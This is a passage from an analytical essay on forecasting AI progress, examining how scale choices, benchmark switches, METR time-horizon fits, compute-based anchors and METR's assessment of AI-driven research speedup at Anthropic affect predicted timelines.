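Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Statements such as "progress is twice as fast as before" depend on this linearity. If a point at the top of the scale is a smaller achievement than a point at the bottom, a rise in points per year may not be a real acceleration.

The table shows an invented series that gains 14 points every year. The fourth column converts each score to 2^((score − 150)/14), which keeps the models in the same order.

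| Year | Score | Gain | Transformed score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 | – | 0.5 | – |
| 1 | 150 | 14 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 164 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 178 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 192 | 14 | 8 | 4 |

Progress is steady in the original scores, but its pace doubles every year in the transformed ones. In year 2, a forecaster with an endpoint of 192 would expect to reach it in two years using the original scale. Using the transformed scale, the forecaster would expect it to take six years, because six units remain and the score rose by one in the past year.

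Benchmark results cannot show which scale is right. If we write A for e^C and B for e^D, the formula becomes

score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

and it predicts exactly the same scores as before. A model's capability grows in a straight line when measured by C and exponentially when measured by A.

One argument for preferring C is that equal steps have a clear meaning on any given benchmark, because a one-unit gain multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever it occurs. But that factor depends on the benchmark's slope, and the benchmarks that separate weak models are different from those that separate strong ones. Steps at the two ends of the scale can be compared only through a chain of benchmarks in between.

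The best-known acceleration in the index is from 6 to 14 points a year. The line for models without reasoning runs from about 123 to 136, and the line for reasoning models starts at 137. Because the lines cover separate parts of the scale, the speedup could partly reflect a change near 136 in how much improvement a point represents.

If we stretch every distance below 136 by a factor of 14/6, progress becomes a steady 14 points a year and the acceleration disappears. A benchmark that separates models only below 136 fits the stretched scale equally well if we divide its slope by the same factor. Only benchmarks that separate models on both sides of 136 can provide evidence against the stretching, because their curves would need to be more than twice as steep above 136 as below it to fit the stretched scale.

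That would be visible in clean data, but these data are noisy. The Rosetta Stone paper replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the line fitted the scores about equally well. If the data cannot distinguish those two shapes, they may not rule out a moderate bend in the scale either. It would be useful to refit the index with several different curves and check whether the speedup still appears each time.

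Other measures also support an acceleration, but its size varies between them. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the rate of progress on the index had nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterward. The logarithm of METR's time horizon grew only 40% faster from October 2024. The two figures cannot both describe the same quantity, so it is less certain that AI progress doubled its pace than that it sped up.

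Statistical tests can also detect acceleration where there is none. The Rosetta Stone researchers found a break in their own series in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. When they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

People's impressions do not always match the scale either. By the paper's estimates, capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but many users found the later step less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, and that the estimates for the oldest models are unreliable. A unit near the top of the scale may also make less difference to ordinary users.

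### Replacing one test with another

The simplest way to lengthen a series is to switch to a new version of a test when the old one wears out, and to treat the results as one trend. This is safe if the two versions differ by a constant. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked this for two pairs of tests, using AI systems that had taken both. For each pair he fitted a line:

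new result = a + b × old result

If the slope b is 1, the new test shifts every result by the same amount and the rate of progress stays the same. If b is 1.2, the same progress looks 20% faster on the new test.

One pair was METR's two task suites, Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. Seven systems had results on both, and the slope of the new results against the old on logarithmic scales was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If the time horizon doubled every seven months on the old suite, it would double every 5.8 months on the new one. After ten doublings on the old suite, the horizon would have grown about four times as much on the new one.

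The other pair was MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which is harder and has different questions and more answer options. For this pair, the result depends on the scale, even though the six systems and their scores stay the same.

| Scale for both tests | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logits | 0.976 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

If a forecaster followed MMLU until it saturated and then continued with MMLU-Pro, the pace of progress would seem to rise by 31% at the switch when measured in percentage points. It would nearly double in logarithms and hardly change in logits. AI could have improved at a constant pace throughout.

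The result in logits fits well with the S-curve behind the capability index, which also works in logits, but the support is weak. The confidence interval for that slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so the true link could still distort the rate by 15% or 20%. With so few systems, Costa's method has at least an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only if it is about 25% or more. He estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 31 shared systems for the METR suites and 23 for the MMLU pair.

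Costa also treats the old results as free of error, but they contain some. Random error in them tends to lower the estimated slopes, so the true slopes may be somewhat higher. He presents the MMLU comparison as a stress test because the two tests do not measure quite the same thing.

Developers and evaluators could make these links much stronger by running each new version of a test on a few dozen older models that cover the whole range of scores. The cost would be modest because old models are often cheap to run. But companies eventually withdraw these models, and then nobody can fill in the missing results.

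The same shortage of overlapping data affects forecasts based on computation. Costa collected public records on 62 systems up to August 12, 2026, and only seven had both an estimate of their training computation and a METR time horizon. The missing data follow a pattern:

| Type of system | Number | With computation estimate | With time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
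| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

The computation was known for every open-weight system, meaning one that anyone can download, but none had a time horizon in Costa's sample. Most of the closed systems had time horizons, but their developers have become more secretive, and none of the selected closed systems from 2026 had a computation estimate. A line through the seven systems with both figures would therefore describe only older closed models.

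Costa chose the 62 systems for his analysis, so these shares may not hold for AI models in general. A single organization, METR, also produced most of the quantitative results that he counted as substantive, with 52 of the 71 (73%) coming from its newer task suite. If the tasks in that suite are unrepresentative, all 52 results share the same bias, and collecting more of them would make a trend look more certain without correcting that bias.

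## Fitting a growth curve to task length

METR introduced the time horizon metric in March 2025. It has since lowered its estimate of the metric's doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months, which roughly halves the predicted time to reach any given horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works now:

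1. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
2. An AI agent, meaning a model connected to software that lets it use tools, attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated or ran out of its computing budget.
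3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which this curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR finds the 80% horizon in the same way.
5. METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 has the formula

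p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.81 and determine the rest of the curve.

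| Length of task for a human expert | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

By this curve, GPT-5 was 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person half a minute or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% reliability at any length.

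Task length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for AI. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours is expected to succeed on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance on any particular one can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

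The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task has to be a single piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Why the estimated doubling time fell

METR published a larger set of tasks in January 2026, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*, and extended it again in November. The table shows the doubling times from these releases and the annual growth each implies.

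| Published | Tasks | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 2019–2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | 228 | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | 228 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | 228 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Extended again | Up to GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

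The November results come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of about one working week for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra.

The choice of period affects the doubling time most. All three rows for January 2026 use the same method, but the doubling time falls by more than half when the fit starts in 2024 instead of 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) found the same pattern in the older data, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A fit over a short period reflects a real change sooner, but it includes fewer models, so one unusually good release can change the result a lot.

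The estimate also changed when METR revised its task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. On the revised set, the first GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. This fits Costa's finding that the same progress looks about 20% faster on the new tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

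Part of the fast growth since 2023 may come from a range in the middle of the scale where longer tasks are only slightly harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

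The best models were at the bottom of that easy stretch in 2023 and had passed it by early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a task length of an hour. A trend that starts with GPT-4 therefore covers the whole stretch. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth since late 2025, from about five hours to a working week, because all of that growth happened above it.

Human completion times are another source of error, particularly for long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between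 people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

This makes sense because an error that affects every task equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move a forecast by about four months at the fast rate. An error that affected only long tasks could also change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's strongest professionals did the hardest tasks. If so, their times would make those tasks look too short, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

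The estimates also became less precise as models outgrew the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the fast rate. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the January set. The extended set has much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so it should separate the strongest models better. It also has more open-ended tasks, and changing both the kind and length of tasks makes the new trend harder to compare with the old.

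### From a working week to a working year

The wait is the number of remaining doublings multiplied by the doubling time:

T = d × log₂(H / h)

Here d is the doubling time, h is the current horizon and H is the endpoint. A horizon of one working week (40 hours) has to double 2.1 times to reach a working month (167 hours) and 5.6 times to reach a working year (2,000 hours).

To repeat the calculation at 80% reliability, we need a current 80% horizon, which we can estimate from the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon in earlier models. That ratio was 5.5 for GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was almost 14 (14.5 hours to 1 hour 3 minutes) in METR's first figures, before METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, these ratios imply an 80% horizon of 7.3 or 2.9 hours.

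| Starting horizon | Months to 167 hours, fast | Months to 167 hours, slow | Months to 2,000 hours, fast | Months to 2,000 hours, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% success | 7 | 14 | 20 | 40 |
| 7.3 hours at 80% success | 16 | 32 | 29 | 57 |
| 2.9 hours at 80% success | 21 | 41 | 34 | 66 |

The fast columns use a doubling time of 3.6 months, and the slow ones use seven months. In the first row, which counts from September 2026, when Astra was new, AI would reach month-long tasks in the spring of 2027 at the fast rate or at the end of that year at the slow rate. It would reach year-long tasks in the spring of 2028 or around the end of 2029.

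Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 9 to 14 months at the fast rate, and two to three times the wait for month-long tasks. METR has found very similar trends at both success rates, so a forecaster can reasonably use one doubling time for both, though the starting point is much less certain.

As before, extrapolating the hours in a straight line gives a far longer wait. The best horizon rose from about 5.3 hours in November 2025 to about 40 hours ten months later, a gain of 3.5 hours a month. At that pace, it would take 47 years to reach 2,000 hours. The past data are strong evidence against a straight-line fit, because the number of hours gained per month has grown enormously since 2019.

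### Whether any length means human level

None of these lengths is an obvious endpoint. Someone with a full-time job works 2,000 hours a year, but many jobs consist of separate tasks that each take a few hours or days. An AI with a horizon of one week might handle all of those tasks if it were reliable enough. Other work takes months because each step depends on what happened before, and much of it involves other people.

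METR also bases the horizon on professionals who start each task with little background knowledge, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of an employee who knows the project. The tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can check most of the results. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Models still lag behind people on judgment tasks in the November set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolated 80% horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work.

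Even within programming, the measured time horizon depends on the tasks. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, horizons are almost four times as long as METR's, with a similar doubling time. A factor of four is two doublings, so a forecaster who used WeirdML would expect AI to reach a given horizon about seven months sooner at the fast rate, or 14 months sooner at the slow one. The similar doubling times are some evidence that METR's trend isn't peculiar to its tasks, though both sets of tasks involve code and have checkable answers.

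The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate the task length required for one of its milestones, the "automated coder," an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, lowered the 80% horizon he thought this would require from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings from the growth needed, or six to seven months at the group's then-current doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

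By August, Lifland and colleagues listed this choice among the method's major weaknesses. They did not know what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. A model could have a very long horizon on well-specified programming tasks and still be poor at deciding what to build. That is one reason they turned to measuring how much AI speeds up engineers, as discussed earlier.

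### The case for an exponential

All the waits above assume a constant doubling time, which makes growth exponential. METR chose this curve because it fitted the results for models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. METR also saw no slowdown that would justify an S-curve. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change where the fitted curve levels off.

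GPT-6 Astra is a test of these fits. The table extends each of METR's January trends ten months forward from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

| Trend fitted to | Doubling time | Predicted horizon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 26 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 56 hours |

The reported horizon was about 40 hours, well above what the long-run trend predicts and between the predictions of the two more recent trends. An exponential therefore still fits the data, but with a shorter doubling time than in 2019–2025. This comparison is rough because the starting point and the result come from different sets of tasks.

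It is unclear how long the faster rate will last. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the speedup to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful answers and works best when a computer can check the result. Epoch AI therefore cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

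*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Developers could increase the computing used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets while its share was small, but the two have to grow at similar rates once that share is large. This is a plausible reason to expect a slowdown, but the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November does not indicate that one has begun.

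Exponential growth in task length also doesn't establish that capability grows exponentially. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that this claim needs a scale with equal steps. The easy stretch that Fithian found shows that human time isn't such a scale.

### The case for faster growth

Some forecasters expect each doubling of task length to take less time than the one before. People don't seem to need many new skills to work on a two-year project instead of a one-year project. Very long tasks may likewise be no harder than long ones for an AI that has learned to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them. AI can also speed up AI research, which would shorten later doublings further.

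Suppose each doubling takes a fraction r as long as the previous one. If the first takes d months, then n doublings take

T = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes d = 3.6 months and each later one takes r = 0.9 times as long as the one before, the horizon grows from 40 hours to 2,000 in 16 months, instead of the 20 it would take at a constant doubling time. The total can never exceed 36 months, however many doublings it includes, so the horizon becomes infinite in three years. An infinite horizon would only mean that the AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of every length. But the formula is misleading because it makes the final doublings take almost no time, when companies would still have to run experiments and build computers.

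Expecting progress to accelerate made the AI Futures Project's spring forecast about a year and a half earlier. At a constant doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, the 80% horizon would grow from about an hour, for Claude Opus 4.6, to one working year between late 2029 and early 2030. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028.

The group's scenario *AI 2027* used an accelerating curve that reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. After GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reader replying to tdo called this strong evidence against the curve, since another model would need an eightfold improvement within months. The reader was right about 2025, as even in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about an hour, almost two doublings short of four hours. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress across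 their measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%.

That failure is evidence against one curve, not against acceleration in general. The group's newer AI Futures Model represents the cause of acceleration directly. Its main input is effective compute, training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The forecasters set how much effective compute an automated coder would require, originally using time horizons. As the simulated AI automates more research, algorithms improve faster, so effective compute grows faster too.

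In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress at least 1.7 times by November. In November, Lifland and colleagues derived the same figure from METR's report on Anthropic. In response, they kept only the simulated futures that matched it and tried several simpler extrapolations. The table shows when each method predicts a "superhuman AI researcher," an AI that a company would choose to rely on alone over the best human researchers working without AI.

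| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping futures that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

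Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. All the forecasters in the group now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. None of the simpler methods in the table extends METR's time horizon.

The five dates agree fairly well, but several depend on uncertain estimates of how much AI is already speeding up research, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. The filtered model's predictions also depend on how progress unfolded before November. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the predicted dates moved later, because many of the fastest futures had been accelerating for less time or at a different rate. The forecasters had not settled on why the original model was wrong, so it is hard to know whether filtering its results has corrected the problem.

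### The case for an S-curve

Others expect growth to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth in hours slows, was June 6, 2025.

Ge and colleagues' curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes against the measured horizons, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. The comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because the two curves minimize different errors. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon in minutes, so the newest models, which have long horizons, largely determine the fit, and GPT-2 has little effect.

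A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Models released shortly before and after the fitted inflection point, June 2025, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, which puts the ceiling at roughly 200 minutes. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December, two months before the paper appeared. That estimate was uncertain enough that it could have been a fluke. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 rules out a 200-minute ceiling, since even the bottom of its confidence interval is 5.3 hours (about 320 minutes).

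Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a contribution from reasoning. Each factor follows its own S-curve. They estimated that growth in basic ability began to slow in November 2024 and that growth in the contribution from reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026. On this view, progress looked exponential because a new technology took over as an old one leveled off, and it will stop looking exponential unless another technology takes over from reasoning.

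Some evidence supports separating the two. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of only about three minutes, and these horizons had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, much more slowly than METR's. The benchmarks differ from METR's tasks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to reasoning. The steady yearly doubling gives little sign that basic ability leveled off in 2024.

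The November measurements came five months after the predicted slowdown in reasoning and still gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. This counts against the predicted date but not the broader hypothesis, because developers may have found other improvements or reasoning may level off later. Ge and colleagues said they were showing that exponential forecasts are fragile, not making a rigorous forecast of their own, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their broader hypothesis is hard to test because any continued growth can be explained afterward by another breakthrough.

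### When the curves would separate

The table shows four curves extended from a horizon of 40 hours. The accelerating curve is the example above, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The S-curve is based on the assumption that growth has just reached its inflection point, so its ceiling is 80 hours.

| Curve | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
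| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 127 hours | 403 hours | 4,064 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 72 hours | 131 hours | 431 hours |
| Accelerating | 133 hours | 576 hours | About 55,000 hours |
| S-curve | 73 hours | 79 hours | 80 hours |

After six months, the fast exponential and the accelerating curve differ by only 5%, far less than METR can measure. After a year, they are still within a factor of 1.5. The slow exponential and the S-curve are just as hard to tell apart at first, so a horizon of about 70 hours in spring 2027 would show that growth had slowed, but not whether it was about to stop.

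## Choosing between years, computation and research effort

Forecasters who extend a trend plotted against dates assume that computation, research staff and algorithms will keep growing or improving as before. A forecaster who doubts this can measure the remaining gap in effective compute, which combines training computation with gains from better algorithms, and then estimate how fast each will grow.

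### One gap at two rates of growth

Suppose human level requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute than the best current AI has, and that training computation and algorithms each add half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year. These rates are round numbers close to published estimates. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, puts the growth in computation at threefold a year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of language modeling about every eight months, which is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain a year.

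| What happens to training computation | Growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 3.2-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 4 |
| Stops growing | 3.2-fold a year | 8 |

The actual wait could easily fall outside this range. If spending stopped growing but the price of computation kept falling tenfold every 7.7 years, the rate that Xu and Shulman used, the wait would be 6.3 years. But researchers also need computation to test new algorithms. If frozen spending also halved the rate of algorithmic progress, the wait would be 10.5 years.

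Measuring the distance to human-level AI in computation lets a forecaster account for a slowdown in spending before it appears in test results. But the forecaster then has to estimate how much computation human-level AI requires.

### Three ways to set the endpoint

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the early forecasters Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations per second a brain performs and predicted that AGI would arrive when computers matched that number. Moravec predicted in 1988 that this would happen in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg each predicted around 2000 that it would happen in the late 2020s.

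Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used test scores instead. OpenAI had published results for GPT-3 models of eight sizes on dozens of language benchmarks. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that zero meant guessing, then fitted S-curves to estimate how much more training would bring them close to the maximum. He thought this endpoint, near-perfect performance on the tests, was at least three orders of magnitude of computation away, and more likely than not within five or six.

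The main objection is that these were short language tasks, so reaching the ceiling would not show that AI could do anyone's job. Later results confirmed both the forecast and the objection. GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much training computation as GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is less than two orders of magnitude. If better algorithms also added half an order of magnitude a year between the two releases, GPT-4 had about 3.2 orders of magnitude more effective compute, close to the short end of Finnveden's range. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, GPT-3 scored 79% and GPT-4 scored 95%, about as high as people score. But GPT-4 could not replace most office workers, and researchers moved on to harder tests.

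Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological reference points. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 operations. The highest was all the computation performed over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10^41 operations. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, which were based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

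Cotra combined these requirements with forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs tells us little about the amount the other needs. Similarly, a bird's diet doesn't tell us how much fuel a jet engine burns. This is a good reason to distrust any single anchor, but a weaker objection to a range spanning seventeen orders of magnitude.

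Cotra's forecast assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, which turned out to be a weakness. A later estimate for language models was one halving every eight months. Over a decade, algorithms would reduce the computation required by 4.5 orders of magnitude at that rate, compared with 1.2 at one halving every 2.5 years. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040.

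Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach in 2023. Their human reference point was writing that a judge cannot tell from a person's, for texts as long as a scientific paper. The method uses the fact that a model's error in predicting text falls predictably as training computation grows. Let δ be the amount by which this error exceeds the lowest possible error, per token. An ideal judge then needs about

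ln(k) / δ

tokens to become confident, at odds of k to 1, about whether a person or the model wrote a text. With δ = 0.1, odds of 10 to 1 take 23 tokens. With δ = 0.001, they take 2,300, or a few pages.

Cutting δ tenfold takes six or seven orders of magnitude more computation, according to a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022. Fooling an ideal judge for the length of a paper would therefore take an enormous amount of computation. Human judges are much worse than ideal ones, so fooling them takes less, but how much less is uncertain. Epoch AI's version of the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2033.

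Barnett and Besiroglu meant the requirement as an upper bound, because a system might do excellent research in a style that is obviously not human. The main objection is that imitating text is not the same as doing the work. Since 2024, developers have increasingly trained models with reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at mathematics without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. δ is therefore no longer a good measure of how close AI is to human level.

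None of these methods produced an endpoint that other forecasters could agree on. The AI Futures Model still measures progress in effective compute, but Lifland and colleagues now consider using AI companies' revenue, as well as the coding speedup discussed earlier, to set its endpoint.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these forecasts treat AI as the product of research. AI now also does some of that research, so progress in AI can change how fast the gap closes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of this.

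From August 12 to October 29, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training computation, hiring and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models.

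METR's estimate of a doubled pace has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the baseline pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It covers only well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The measured part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
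| Other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Depending on the assumption, the estimate ranges from almost no speedup to a near tripling, because equal steps on the index may not represent equal improvements.

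METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison with those companies is misleading.

Some of the increase may be a one-time jump, because Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump and no change in pace, but that the unreleased models are not. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) allowed for both a jump at Mythos and a faster pace afterward, and found that the later pace was 1.63 times the earlier one. That is still a large acceleration, but a forecaster who extended the full 1.9 would be counting part of the jump again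 every year.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because an idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

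Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

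The redactions make the 80% figure especially hard to assess, since the public index can show a speedup but not its cause. Still, METR's conclusion was close to Anthropic's private one. The company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, its private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR considered it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

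### From doubled progress to a tenfold rise in labor

A doubling of progress requires much more than a doubling of research labor, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Cotra measures progress in effective compute. Training computation did not speed up, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. She estimates that algorithmic progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and widens this to 2–3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
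2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computation for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally and that experimental computation did not speed up. Labor must then have risen by the square of 2–3, or 4–9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Staying at the higher speed takes more and more labor, so after several months of it Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten.

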